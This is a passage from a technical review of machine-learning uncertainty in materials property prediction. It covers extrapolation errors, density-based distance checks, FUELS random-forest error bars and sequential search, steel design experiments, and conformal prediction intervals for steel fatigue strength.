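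Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, used both kinds of split to test predictions of formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, for 9,024 layered compounds. They compared a neural network trained in one piece with a simple regression on features from networks trained earlier on other data. Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, also used both kinds of split, with a random forest and 58,332 calculated values of the work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface.

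| Property and model | Familiar cases | New structure or material | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel yield strength, CrabNet (MPa) | 52 | – | 740 |
| Steel yield strength, difference method (MPa) | 156 | – | 591 |
| Formation energy, network in one piece (eV per atom) | 0.063 | 0.120 | 0.378 |
| Formation energy, simple regression (eV per atom) | 0.055 | 0.099 | 0.205 |
| Work function, random forest (eV) | 0.104 | 0.12 | 1.87 |

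The formation-energy rows give root-mean-square errors, and the other rows give average errors. In the two datasets with both splits, extreme values were harder to predict than new materials, and much harder for the work function. A random forest cannot predict values outside its training range, but the simple regression can continue a trend, and the regression's error grew less than the network's. Sugiura and Mizoguchi found that continuing a trend works where chemistry changes gradually and fails where the type of bonding changes or an element is rare in the training data.

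R² understates the decline in accuracy. The one-piece network's error was six times as large on extreme values as in the random test, but its R² fell only from 0.993 to 0.914 because the extreme energies cover a wide range.

This result is a concern for the strongest steels. An engineer can tell in advance that a steel belongs to a new family, but not that it will be stronger than any steel in the data, because strength is what the model is supposed to predict.

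### Measuring distance from the training data

Schultz and colleagues turn the density of the training data around an input into a dissimilarity d:

d = 1 − (density at the new input) / (highest density at any training point)

The value of d is 0 where the training data are densest. The density is made up of bumps of limited width, so d is exactly 1 for any input outside all of them.

The measure gives sensible results for the S355N stresses when the bumps extend 50 MPa to each side. The value of d is 0 at 490 MPa, where the data are densest, and 0.88 for the isolated training specimen at 674 MPa. Among the test specimens, d is 0.94 for the one at 427 MPa and 1 for the other 12, so the check classifies nearly the whole test set as extrapolation.

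The density d does not show how large the errors will be. The specimens at 411 and 335 MPa both have a d of 1, but the straight line predicted the life at 411 MPa to within 1% and underestimated the lives at 335 MPa by a factor of about 2.5. The density depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for the straight line and for the Gaussian process that failed.

Schultz and colleagues related d to prediction error by holding out clusters of materials, sorting all the held-out predictions by d and dividing them into ten bins. They called a bin reliable if the model's error was smaller than the error from always guessing the average. For a random forest that predicted the yield strength of steels, a d cutoff of 0.85 perfectly separated the reliable bins from the unreliable ones. They acknowledge that choosing a cutoff from so few bins can overfit.

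For individual steels, d was much less effective at separating accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. The best cutoff by the paper's criterion accepted every prediction, and 36% of them had errors at least as large as the typical error from guessing the average. Some predictions far from the data are right by luck and some close to it are wrong, so d describes the average reliability of a region better than the error for one steel.

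*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) extends the method to 33 properties. The number of inputs also matters, because density is hard to estimate in many dimensions. In one dataset, Schultz and colleagues found that the check worked better with 25 or 50 inputs than with 75 or more. The NIMS steels have 25 inputs, which is within the favourable range, but 437 steels are few for so many dimensions. Compressing the inputs and then using only the nearest training examples can also limit the problem, as *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) does for models of atoms.

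### Error bars that fail along with the predictions

Large errors far from the data would be tolerable if the error bars grew to match. Schultz and colleagues tested whether they did by dividing each error by the standard deviation the model predicted for it. If the error bars are right, these ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The miscalibration area measures how far the actual distribution departs from that curve.

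Meng and colleagues applied the test to their work-function model, a random forest whose raw error bars are the spread of its trees' predictions. The scaled errors had a standard deviation of 0.68, which meant the bars were too wide. They rescaled the bars until the standard deviation was 1.00, which made them right on average. But the prediction error and the miscalibration area both still rose with distance from the training data, so the error bars became less reliable as the predictions got worse.

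Rescaling cannot prevent this when the correction is fitted to errors from familiar cases. Conformal prediction has a similar limitation because it needs calibration data that resemble the cases it will be used on. Schultz and colleagues found the same decline when they predicted steel yield strength with a random forest, and in that case d separated good error bars from bad ones. With neural networks, using d worked no better than accepting all the error bars, because they were unreliable in most bins, including some close to the data.

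Meng and colleagues therefore filtered the candidate surfaces by distance before using the error bars. They rejected every surface with d above 0.97, the point at which the error reached about half the standard deviation of the dataset. This left 10.5 million of about 11 million candidates. They then calculated the work functions of a small selection with extreme predictions, and about 80% agreed with the predictions within the error bars. A bar of one standard deviation should cover about 68%, so the bars were, if anything, slightly cautious. This result applies only to candidates that passed the filter.

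Some uncertainty estimates are only weakly related to a model's failures. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) examines a model of the forces between atoms. It estimates uncertainty by shifting the atoms slightly and measuring how much the prediction changes. Across 200 materials, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the model's failures was only 0.125, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the 50 materials with the highest uncertainty, the correlation was slightly negative. Small shifts test whether the prediction is stable for similar atomic positions, but a stable prediction can still be wrong.

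A distance check can also fail if it uses features that omit what makes a material unfamiliar. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors of unfamiliar materials on neural networks that predict properties from crystal structure. The detectors used the networks' internal features, which are the numbers a network calculates from its inputs before making a prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best detector averaged 0.531 over 264 settings. In three of the five prediction tasks, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar materials could not tell them apart. The two groups often differed clearly in chemical composition, but the networks had discarded that information because it wasn't needed to predict the property.

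These results conflict less with those of Schultz and colleagues than they seem to. Yu and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise a held-out chemical or structural group, and in 111 of the 264 settings the network predicted that group at least as well as familiar materials. The detectors did better in settings where the errors grew. The practical lesson for an engineer using a neural network is to measure distance on the steel's composition and heat treatment as well as on the network's internal features, though Yu and colleagues did not test that approach on their data.

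### Reading an interval and a distance together

A wide interval is a good reason to test before using a prediction. But when a Gaussian process predicts far from its data, the interval's width depends mainly on the standard deviation assumed beforehand, and the true value can still lie outside the interval. The central prediction can also be reasonable when the interval is wide. The straight line for S355N had its widest intervals at the lowest stresses, yet its errors there would have been acceptable for a first estimate.

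An interval can be narrow because the model has many consistent measurements at similar inputs, or because it relies on an assumption instead, such as a slope imposed at inducing points or a fixed amount of scatter. These cases look the same from the interval alone, but the distance check can help to distinguish them. A narrow interval deserves some trust if d is small and the intervals have had good coverage for similar steels. When d is near 1, the narrow interval rests on the model's assumptions, and an engineer should ask what they are and whether they hold for the new steel.

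A large d means that the training data offer little support for the prediction, but the prediction may still be right. A small d means that the data contain similar recipes, but the steel can still be stronger or weaker than any measured so far.

None of these checks detects a change in something that the data do not record. Meng and colleagues mention an example from electronics. Tungsten has a work function of about 4.5 eV, but a layer of barium and oxygen less than one atom thick lowers it to about 2 eV. A model that receives only the base metal as input would predict the same value for the coated surface as for bare tungsten. The distance would be small and the interval narrow, even though the prediction would be more than twice the true value.

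The S355N model compares specimens only by stress, so any two at 480 MPa have the maximum similarity, η². Even if one is polished and dry and the other is rough and wet with salt water, which shortens fatigue life, the predicted mean, the variance and d are the same for both. The NIMS data have a similar gap because they all come from rotating bending, so a familiar steel in a part under push-pull loading would pass every check. Catching such a case requires knowing how the new part differs from the test specimens, or testing the steel under service conditions.

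## FUELS: a random forest with error bars that chooses the next steel to test

The Gaussian process for S355N steel had one input, the stress. The NIMS steels have more than twenty, and most of the accurate models for them consist of decision trees, which have no built-in variance. *High-Dimensional Materials and Process Optimization using Data-driven Experimental Design*, a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues at the software company Citrine Informatics, presents a way to calculate one. Using fatigue strength as their example, they argue that an engineer who can't tell a confident prediction from a wild extrapolation doesn't know whether the model needs more data before anyone uses it in design.

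FUELS (Forests with Uncertainty Estimates for Learning Sequentially) is a method that gives every prediction of a random forest an error bar, then uses the predictions and error bars to choose the next material to test.

### Tracing the uncertainty to single steels

Each tree in the forest is trained on 437 random draws, with replacement, from the 437 steels. A given steel appears once per tree on average, but it is absent from about 37% of the trees' samples and appears two or three times in others. FUELS uses these chance differences to estimate how much the prediction for a new steel depends on each training steel. If the prediction depends heavily on a few of them, a slightly different dataset would have led to a different prediction.

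Two methods measure this dependence. The jackknife-after-bootstrap compares the average prediction of the trees trained without a particular steel with the average of all trees. The infinitesimal jackknife calculates the covariance between the number of copies of the steel in each tree and that tree's prediction. Suppose each extra copy of a spring steel raises a tree's prediction by 10 MPa. The trees without it then predict 10 MPa less than the average tree, and the covariance is also 10 MPa, because the number of copies has a variance of about 1. If the first copy instead adds 20 MPa and further copies add nothing, the jackknife-after-bootstrap gives 12.6 MPa and the infinitesimal jackknife gives 7.4 MPa, so it makes sense to combine them.

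The formula for the variance of the prediction at input x is

σ²(x) = Σᵢ max[σᵢ²(x), ω] + σ̃²(x)

and the contribution of training steel i is

σᵢ²(x) = cov(nᵢⱼ, tⱼ)² + (t̄₋ᵢ − t̄)² − e·v/T

tⱼ is the prediction of tree j, nᵢⱼ is the number of copies of steel i in that tree's data, t̄ is the average prediction of all trees, and t̄₋ᵢ is the average prediction of the trees without steel i. T is the number of trees, v is the variance of their predictions, and e is the constant 2.718. Ling and colleagues describe σᵢ² as the average of the two jackknife estimates, but their printed formula adds them. Adding them counts the same influence twice and makes this part of the error bar about 1.4 times as wide as averaging would.

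The term e·v/T, the Monte Carlo correction, allows for the limited number of trees. Even a steel with no influence on the prediction will show a small difference by chance, and squaring makes every such difference positive, so they add up. With 400 training steels and 1,000 trees whose predictions have a standard deviation of 50 MPa, these chance differences alone would produce an error bar of about 52 MPa. The correction subtracts the expected size of this effect. This can make some contributions negative, so FUELS replaces any that fall below a small threshold, ω, with ω.

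The jackknife terms describe the uncertainty from limited data. They can miss measurement noise and the effects of unrecorded variables, such as the size of the largest inclusion. FUELS therefore adds σ̃, which comes from a single small decision tree. For 437 steels, the tree is limited to about four successive splits, so it sorts the steels into at most 16 groups and assigns each group its own extra error. Ling and colleagues keep the tree small to avoid overfitting.

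Every quantity in these formulas comes from a tree's output, so once an input exceeds the highest value at which any tree splits on it, the prediction and its error bar both stop changing, whereas a Gaussian process's error bar would grow. FUELS can detect sparse regions within the data, but it can miss the kind of extrapolation that worried Ling and colleagues.

*Citrine Informatics*, the company's 2026 account of its software, describes the same approach and warns that a model's predicted uncertainty is often misleadingly small in regions not covered by its training data. The company advises users to list in advance the recipes not worth considering, so that the search excludes them.

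### Checking the error bars

Ling and colleagues tested the error bars on four datasets: the steels, 546 superconductors, 195 thermoelectric materials (which turn heat into electricity) and 167 magnetocaloric materials (which can be used for magnetic cooling). They used eight-fold cross-validation, repeated 16 times, and divided each error by its predicted standard deviation, as Schultz and colleagues later did. The results roughly followed a bell curve but had heavier tails.

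Ling and colleagues also tried one constant error bar per dataset. They predicted each training material using only the trees that had not been trained on it, then took the root-mean-square error of those predictions. This constant drastically overstated the error for many of the superconductors and thermoelectric materials. They do not mention the same problem for steel, but Boruah's errors were much larger for the strongest steels, so a constant error bar would probably fit steel badly too.

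The heavy tails matter to a designer because they make large errors more common than in a bell curve, where an error of more than three standard deviations occurs about once in 370 predictions. Ling and colleagues attribute the heavy tails to influences missing from the data. For example, if laboratories measured conductivity at different temperatures and nobody recorded the temperature, the model cannot account for the difference.

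Because the test held out materials at random, it leaves open how the error bars perform on a new family of steels.

### Three rules for choosing the next test

In sequential learning, a laboratory measures a few materials, trains a model, uses it to choose the next material, measures that one and trains the model again. Ling and colleagues compared three rules for making the choice. One takes the candidate with the highest prediction and another the one with the largest error bar. The third takes the candidate most likely to beat the best material so far. Its chance of doing so, assuming a bell curve, is

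chance = Φ((prediction − best so far) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the invented example below, the strongest steel so far has a fatigue strength of 900 MPa, and each rule picks a different candidate.

| Candidate | Prediction (MPa) | Standard deviation (MPa) | Chance of beating 900 MPa | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 20 | 16% | Highest prediction |
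| B | 850 | 80 | 27% | Most likely to beat the best |
| C | 600 | 120 | 0.6% | Largest error bar |

All three predictions are below 900 MPa because a random forest cannot predict more than the highest strength in its training data. If two steels have the same prediction, below the current best, the one with the wider error bar is more likely to exceed that best. The rule therefore favors unfamiliar steels, as long as their predictions are not too low.

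Ling and colleagues call the highest-prediction rule "maximum expected improvement", but in statistics and in most later studies, expected improvement means the average gain over the current best, with any result below that best counted as zero gain. By this definition, the expected improvement is 1.7 MPa for candidate A and 13 MPa for candidate B.

### Finding the strongest of 437 steels

Each simulated search began with ten randomly chosen materials and ended when it reached the best one in the dataset. Ling and colleagues ran every rule 30 times and compared the results with random choice and with COMBO, a search program based on a Gaussian process. The table gives the average number of tests and its standard error.

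| Dataset | Most likely to beat the best | Highest prediction | Largest error bar | COMBO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel fatigue strength | 24 ± 2 | 28 ± 2 | 86 ± 10 | 27 ± 2 | 219 |
| Superconductors | 73 ± 9 | 98 ± 12 | 52 ± 5 | 80 ± 9 | 273 |
| Thermoelectrics | 32 ± 3 | 37 ± 3 | 29 ± 3 | 38 ± 4 | 98 |
| Magnetocalorics | 47 ± 3 | 51 ± 4 | 61 ± 6 | 57 ± 6 | 84 |

The "most likely" rule found the strongest steel with a ninth as many tests as random choice. On average across the four datasets, it needed about a third as many.

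For steel, the error bars contributed little. The highest-prediction rule ignores them and needed only four more tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 30 runs per rule. Choosing by the largest error bar did much worse, because it tests unusual steels whether or not they are likely to be strong. The largest-error-bar rule did best on the superconductors, where the top material belongs to a small, isolated group. Ling and colleagues conclude that the "most likely" rule consistently performed best, but in their results the largest-error-bar rule needed fewer tests on average on two of the four datasets.

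Random choice is also a weak baseline. Nair and Foppa (2026) point out in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* that experimenters normally rely on prior knowledge. Ling and colleagues found that most of the strongest steels in this dataset form a cluster with low tempering temperatures, which is typical of carburized steel, and that FUELS quickly found this cluster. The dataset contains 48 carburizing steels, including the strongest steel overall. Someone who knew only that carburizing produces high fatigue strength could test those 48 in random order and find the strongest after 24.5 tests on average. FUELS took 24. It learned the value of carburizing from the data, which is impressive for an algorithm, but it would not have saved any tests for a steelmaker who already knew about carburizing.

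### What a search among known steels leaves out

Ling and colleagues acknowledge that all the candidates had already been measured. They argue that this makes the task harder, because researchers mostly measure promising materials, which leaves few obviously bad ones to skip. But the set-up also makes the task easier, because somebody has managed to produce every recipe on the list and the search stops when it reaches the strongest steel. A real laboratory that reached that steel after 24 tests would not know that nothing on the list was stronger.

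Simulated searches can also fail to identify the better model. *From Prediction to Action* (Boley, 2023) compared random forests with Gaussian processes for finding new double perovskites, a family of crystals. The usual accuracy tests favoured the random forests, but the Gaussian processes did better in the actual search, a result that took over a thousand quantum-mechanical calculations to confirm. According to Nair and Foppa, the two had done about equally well in a simulated search on materials with known values, and no better than random choice. Boley proposes a way to estimate search performance from existing data, which identified the better model in this case.

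Finding the strongest steel is also a different task from making a model reliable. A search that succeeds after 24 tests produces a model trained on about two dozen steels, many of them probably carburized. Those data were enough to find the strongest steel, but they are little basis for predicting the strength of a plain carbon steel. Nair and Foppa call the general problem active learning bias. The chosen training data no longer resemble the materials the model will be used on, so the model's measured accuracy can be misleading.

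In *Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery* (2022), Borg, Muckley and colleagues, also at Citrine, simulated searches for compounds with a given band gap, an electronic property of semiconductors. They tracked the model's error on a separate test set after each round and found no clear connection between low error and success in the search. *Uncertainty-aware phase fraction prediction and active-learning-guided out-of-domain discovery* (2026) found that choosing titanium alloys by exploitation, which favours candidates the model already rates highly, barely improved the model's ability to classify alloys.

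The steel result therefore does not answer Ling and colleagues' original question of whether a model needs more data before engineers use it in design. Their search stops when it finds a strong steel, regardless of how reliable the model is. An engineer who has already chosen a steel and wants a reliable estimate of its fatigue strength needs different tests.

### Whether uncertainty speeds up the search

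Rules that use the uncertainty should be compared with choosing the highest prediction, since any reasonable model beats random choice. The best evidence for using the uncertainty comes from Borg and colleagues, who ran 100 trials for each setting, with 50 compounds in the initial training set and none of them in the target range. For every range they tried, choosing the compound most likely to fall in the range found targets faster than choosing by the prediction alone. When the target was the top tenth of band gaps, it found five targets about five times as fast as random choice. Choosing by uncertainty alone was the slowest of the three model-based rules and often slower than random choice.

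More recent results are less clear-cut. *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026), a review, describes a comparison in which deep-learning models typically found the most good materials with either exploitation or a criterion based on information theory, and which of the two did better depended on the dataset. A random forest did best with exploration. The review also reports that simply selecting by similarity was often competitive in the early stages.

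Cao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bgolearn* that their search software needs 40 to 60% fewer experiments than random search, grid search and genetic algorithms. They used it to develop medium-manganese steels that are both strong and ductile. But none of those three methods chooses the candidate with the highest prediction from a trained model, so the comparison does not show how much of the saving comes from the error bars.

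*Uncertainty estimation affects predictor selection and its calibration improves materials optimization* (2026) tests whether better error bars make a search faster. The study used three datasets on creep, the slow stretching of metal under a steady load at high temperature, including one with 173 iron-based alloys. Each simulated search started from the shortest-lived alloys and used expected improvement to look for the longest-lived one. The researchers tested three types of model, both with their original error bars and with error bars rescaled to match the errors on held-out alloys.

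They report that rescaling helped in eight of the nine cases, but in two of those eight the curves before and after rescaling are identical, which leaves six. The rescaling also used the measured lives of a fifth of the alloys, which a real laboratory would have to pay to measure. The model with the most reliable error bars searched fastest among the iron-based alloys, where it was also the most accurate, but the order was reversed in the other two datasets.

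If every error bar doubles, each candidate's expected improvement changes by a different factor, so the ranking by expected improvement may change. The ranking by chance of beating the best steel so far stays the same, because every candidate's distance from the best, measured in standard deviations, is halved. Ling and colleagues favour this second rule, which needs error bars with the right relative sizes but works equally well if they are all too narrow by the same factor. An engineer who used those narrow error bars to set a design value would leave too small a safety margin.

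The number of rounds a laboratory can run also matters. According to *Citrine Informatics*, campaigns of fewer than about ten rounds do only modestly better than random choice, whichever selection rule they use. Ten rounds is a lot for fatigue, where each round means producing a steel and measuring a new S-N curve.

### Steels that researchers made and tested

A few teams have made the steels their models suggested. Wei, van der Zwaag and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of transfer modeling to design new steels*, did so for fatigue without using uncertainty. Their model first uses composition and heat treatment to predict tensile properties, for which data are plentiful, and then uses those properties to predict fatigue strength. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best recipes, searched the carbon and low-alloy steels and produced three candidates with predicted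 fatigue strengths of 682, 692 and 715 MPa.

The team made the 692 MPa steel because it differed most from existing grades. Based on five runouts, they put its fatigue strength between 645 and 690 MPa. The best comparable steel in the data had a fatigue strength of 643 MPa, so the improvement is between 2 and 47 MPa. A point prediction was good enough for this recipe, which stayed close to the training data. The most similar steel in that data has the same kind of composition but less carbon and nickel.

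Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *From creep-life prediction to ultra-creep-resistant steel design*, accounted for uncertainty when designing steels for power plants. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions, on 704 creep results from NIMS. For each steel, they drew new weights 100 times to get 100 predictions and used the standard deviation as the error bar. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for recipes with a long predicted life and a small error bar at 650 °C and 140 MPa. The longest life in the data under those conditions was 288.5 hours.

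The team cast three of the resulting steels and tested two specimens of each. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula from FUELS to their predictions, using the logarithm of life as the model does.

| Steel | Predicted life (hours) | One standard deviation, as a factor | Measured lives (hours) | Calculated chance of beating 288.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 407 | 1.7 | 334 and 575 | 75% |
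| D2 | 562 | 1.9 | 540 and 616 | 86% |
| D3 | 2,189 | 2.6 | 135 and 662 | 98% |

The two steels with the smaller error bars performed as predicted and outlasted every existing steel in the data. D3 fell far short. Its wide error bar was a useful warning but still too narrow, since the specimen that failed after 135 hours was almost three standard deviations below the prediction. Two specimens per steel are too few to tell how much of the difference between them is ordinary scatter.

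Wang and colleagues also found a likely cause. About 22% of D3 was delta-ferrite, a form of iron that reduces creep resistance, compared with 2 to 3% of the other two steels. Thermodynamic calculations from the composition also indicated more delta-ferrite in D3, so a metallurgist might have rejected the recipe before anyone cast it.

The experiment does not directly compare design with and without uncertainty, because the team did not make the recipe designed using a version of the model without error bars. That version predicted a life of about 5,000 hours for the recipe, while the Bayesian model predicted about 870 hours.

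Wang and colleagues penalize a steel for uncertainty, whereas FUELS prefers the more uncertain of two equal predictions. The FUELS rule would have chosen D3 first, with a calculated 98% chance of success. A neural network can predict values far above anything in its training data, and when such a prediction is much too high, only a very wide error bar will lower the calculated chance of success. A random forest cannot overpredict in this way, because it never predicts a value above that of the best material so far.

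The best approach for a laboratory depends on how many steels it can make. If it can cast only three, each one should have a good chance of working, and D1 and D2 are sensible choices. If it can make dozens, an early failure matters less, and its results also improve the model. The two disappointing results for D3 would go into the training data and lower the predictions for similar recipes in the next round.

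## Seven ways to put an interval around a fatigue-strength prediction

Ling and colleagues checked the FUELS error bars only on average over whole datasets, which can hide poor coverage among the strongest steels. Boruah compared seven ways of building 90% prediction intervals for the 437 NIMS steels and measured coverage separately for weak and strong steels. Each of 50 runs randomly split the steels into 262 for training, 87 for calibration and 88 for testing. Six of the seven methods use gradient boosting, and four of those six also use conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out steels.

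### Split conformal prediction

The simplest of the four, split conformal prediction, has these steps:

1. Train the model on the 262 training steels.
2. Predict the strengths of the 87 calibration steels and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the 87 errors and take the 80th smallest.
4. For a new steel, add this error to the prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

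In Boruah's runs, the 80th smallest error averaged about 49 MPa, so a steel with a predicted strength of 520 MPa would have an interval from 471 to 569 MPa.

The number 80 comes from a counting argument. If the new steel is a random draw from the same collection as the calibration steels, its error is equally likely to take any of the 88 places when all 88 errors are sorted. The chance that it is among the 80 smallest is 80/88, or 90.9%. The 79th smallest error would give 79/88, or 89.8%, just short of the target. With n calibration steels and a permitted share of misses α, the position to use is

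k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The argument works for any error distribution and for a model of any quality, since a poor model has large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals. It requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 88 steels is equally probable, so nothing sets the new steel apart from the others. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof along these lines.

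Randomly splitting one dataset makes the test steels exchangeable with the calibration steels. The average coverage near 91% in Boruah's tests therefore follows from how the intervals are calculated, and a bad model would have reached it too. It confirms that the code works but provides no evidence about steels from other sources.

The 90.9% is also an average over many possible calibration sets, and a laboratory has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 87 calibration steels, the standard deviation of that coverage is about three percentage points, so an unlucky laboratory's intervals could contain only 85% of future strengths.

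### Letting the width vary

Split conformal prediction gives every steel the same interval width, although errors are larger for some steels than for others. The other three conformal methods let the width vary.

In normalised conformal prediction, a second model predicts how large the error will be for each steel. Calibration then uses the ratio of the actual error to the predicted one. If the 80th smallest ratio is 2.5, a steel with a predicted error of 10 MPa gets an interval of ±25 MPa, and one with a predicted error of 30 MPa gets ±75 MPa. A model's errors on its own training steels are unrealistically small, so to get errors for training the second model, Boruah divides the training steels into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four.

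Group-wise conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, runs the split conformal procedure separately in each group. Boruah divides the steels into four groups by predicted strength, because the strength of a new steel is unknown, and sets the group boundaries from the training data. Each group has about 22 calibration steels, so the half-width of its intervals is the 21st smallest of 22 errors.

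Conformalized quantile regression starts from two models that predict the ends of the interval directly. The upper model aims for a value that only 5% of strengths exceed. During training, a strength 10 MPa above the predicted limit costs 9.5 points and a strength 10 MPa below it costs only 0.5, which pushes the limit up until about one steel in twenty lies above it. The lower model works the same way in reverse. For each calibration steel, the method then calculates

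E = the larger of (lower limit − strength) and (strength − upper limit)

which is positive if the strength lies outside the limits and negative if it lies inside. The 80th smallest value of E is the correction Q, which moves both limits outwards. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) introduced the method, and *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that Q can be negative, in which case the interval becomes narrower.

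The remaining three methods are baselines without conformal calibration. The first uses the same two quantile models but leaves out Q. The second is the bootstrap ensemble, which measures epistemic uncertainty. Its interval is the range of its 100 models' predictions after dropping the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The third is a Gaussian process of the kind used for S355N steel, with an interval of 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

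### Coverage and width over all steels

| Method | Coverage | Mean width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 91.8% | 97.9 |
| Normalised conformal | 90.6% | 95.0 |
| Group-wise conformal | 93.0% | 106.5 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 92.0% | 200.3 |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% | 72.8 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 65.0% | 46.1 |
| Quantile regression without correction | 76.5% | 156.6 |

The bootstrap intervals miss more than a third of the steels because they leave out the scatter of individual steels around the prediction. Quantile regression without the correction misses almost a quarter, even though only its corrected version has wider intervals. The correction adds 21.8 MPa at each end on average, which raises the coverage to 92% but makes the intervals twice as wide as those of split conformal prediction.

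An engineer with only this table might well choose the Gaussian process, because its coverage is close to 90% and its intervals are a quarter narrower than those of split conformal prediction.

### The strongest quarter

Boruah then divided the test steels into quarters by predicted strength and measured the coverage in each quarter. The table leaves out the two methods with poor overall coverage.

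| Method | Weakest quarter | Second | Third | Strongest quarter | Width in strongest quarter (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 97.9% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 75.8% | 98 |
| Normalised conformal | 90.7% | 94.0% | 90.1% | 87.2% | 170 |
| Group-wise conformal | 92.8% | 93.9% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 201 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 90.8% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 81.6% | 342 |
| Gaussian process | 97.4% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 73.9% | 89 |

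In a typical run, split conformal prediction gives intervals that miss the fatigue strength of about seven of the 88 test steels, and about five of those seven are among the 22 strongest. Its marginal coverage is above 90%, but its conditional coverage for strong steels is only 75.8%.

The average error for these steels is −0.1 MPa, so the model does not systematically overestimate or underestimate them. But their errors spread about 2.6 times as widely as those of the other steels, with standard deviations of 40.9 and 15.7 MPa. This difference explains most of the result. If the errors in the strongest quarter follow a bell curve, a half-width of 49 MPa covers about 77% of them, close to the measured 75.8%. For the other steels, 49 MPa is more than three standard deviations, which is far wider than a 90% interval needs to be.

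Data on strong steels are sparse, as Boruah notes, and unrecorded features such as the size of the largest inclusions may also contribute. Adding strong steels to the training data would reduce the sparsity but would not supply the missing measurements.

The Gaussian process has the lowest coverage for strong steels and the narrowest intervals. Its intervals are 73 MPa wide for the weakest quarter of steels and 89 MPa wide for the strongest. It assumes the same scatter for all steels, so its intervals cannot widen enough when errors are much more spread out in one part of the range.

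Normalised conformal prediction does much better, with intervals that are no wider on average. It narrows them to between 65 and 72 MPa in the three weaker quarters of the steels and widens them to 170 MPa in the strongest quarter. Coverage in the strongest quarter is 87.2%, still slightly below the 90% target. If the errors there followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40.9 MPa, a width of 134 MPa would be enough for 90% coverage, so either large errors are more common than in a bell curve or the second model gives some of the extra width to the wrong steels.

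Group-wise conformal prediction reaches 93.5% coverage in the strongest quarter of steels, with intervals about 200 MPa wide. For a steel with a predicted strength of 900 MPa, the interval is roughly 800 to 1,000 MPa. Split conformal prediction would give a narrower interval, 851 to 949 MPa, but it misses the true strength of such steels about one time in four. If errors are symmetric, half of these misses are steels weaker than the lower end of the interval, which are the misses that matter for a design value.

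Conformalized quantile regression has the widest intervals in every quarter, but they miss 18% of the strongest steels. An interval of ±171 MPa centred on the point prediction would contain nearly all of them. The quantile limits must therefore be off-centre, or far too wide for some steels and too narrow for others. Boruah argued that a single correction for all steels cannot fix limits that are wrong by different amounts for different steels.

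### When the worst group is bad luck

Singling out the quarter with the lowest coverage can make a sound method look bad. Suppose a method's true coverage is 90% in every quarter, and each quarter has 22 test steels. It should miss about two steels per quarter, but by chance it will miss four in some quarters and none in others. The lowest of the four observed coverages averages about 83%. Someone who reports only the lowest would wrongly conclude that the method fails for one group.

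The problem is familiar to statisticians. *Knowing what you know* (2020) proposed worst-slab coverage, the lowest coverage in any slice of the input space that contains a set share of the data. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that this measure exaggerates failures when there is little test data. One remedy is to find the worst slice in one half of the test data and measure its coverage in the other half. According to *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026), coverage measured this way is often very close to the target.

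A follow-up study, Boruah's *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026), applied a different correction to five datasets: the NIMS steels, concrete compressive strength, semiconductor band gaps, superconductor critical temperatures and, as a control from outside materials science, California house prices. It again used 50 random splits and the same gradient-boosting settings.

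The correction takes the amount by which the worst quarter's coverage falls below the method's overall coverage and subtracts the shortfall that chance alone would produce. The result is the excess. A simulation estimates the chance shortfall by assuming that every quarter has the overall coverage and using the number of test cases in each. Boruah compares each quarter with the method's overall coverage rather than with 90%, so that a method that covers too few cases everywhere does not also appear uneven.

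For the steels, chance accounts for a large part of every shortfall.

| Method, fatigue data | Worst quarter below overall coverage (points) | Expected by chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 17.7 | 6.5 | 11.2 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Group-wise conformal | 9.4 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Normalised conformal | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.9 |

Each shortfall is an average over 50 splits, using the worst quarter in each split, which is not always the strongest quarter. On the two largest datasets, with more than 4,000 test cases each, chance accounts for only about one point of the shortfall.

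### Two conclusions that changed

Boruah also counted the splits in which the shortfall was larger than in 95% of the simulations. A method with equal coverage in every quarter would have such a shortfall in 5% of splits. Boruah counted a method as failing on a dataset if it had one in more than half of the splits.

| Method | Steel fatigue (437) | Concrete (1,030) | Band gaps (4,604) | House prices (20,640) | Superconductors (21,263) |
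|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 60% | 24% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Normalised conformal | 4% | 8% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 24% | 24% | 98% | 10% | 30% |
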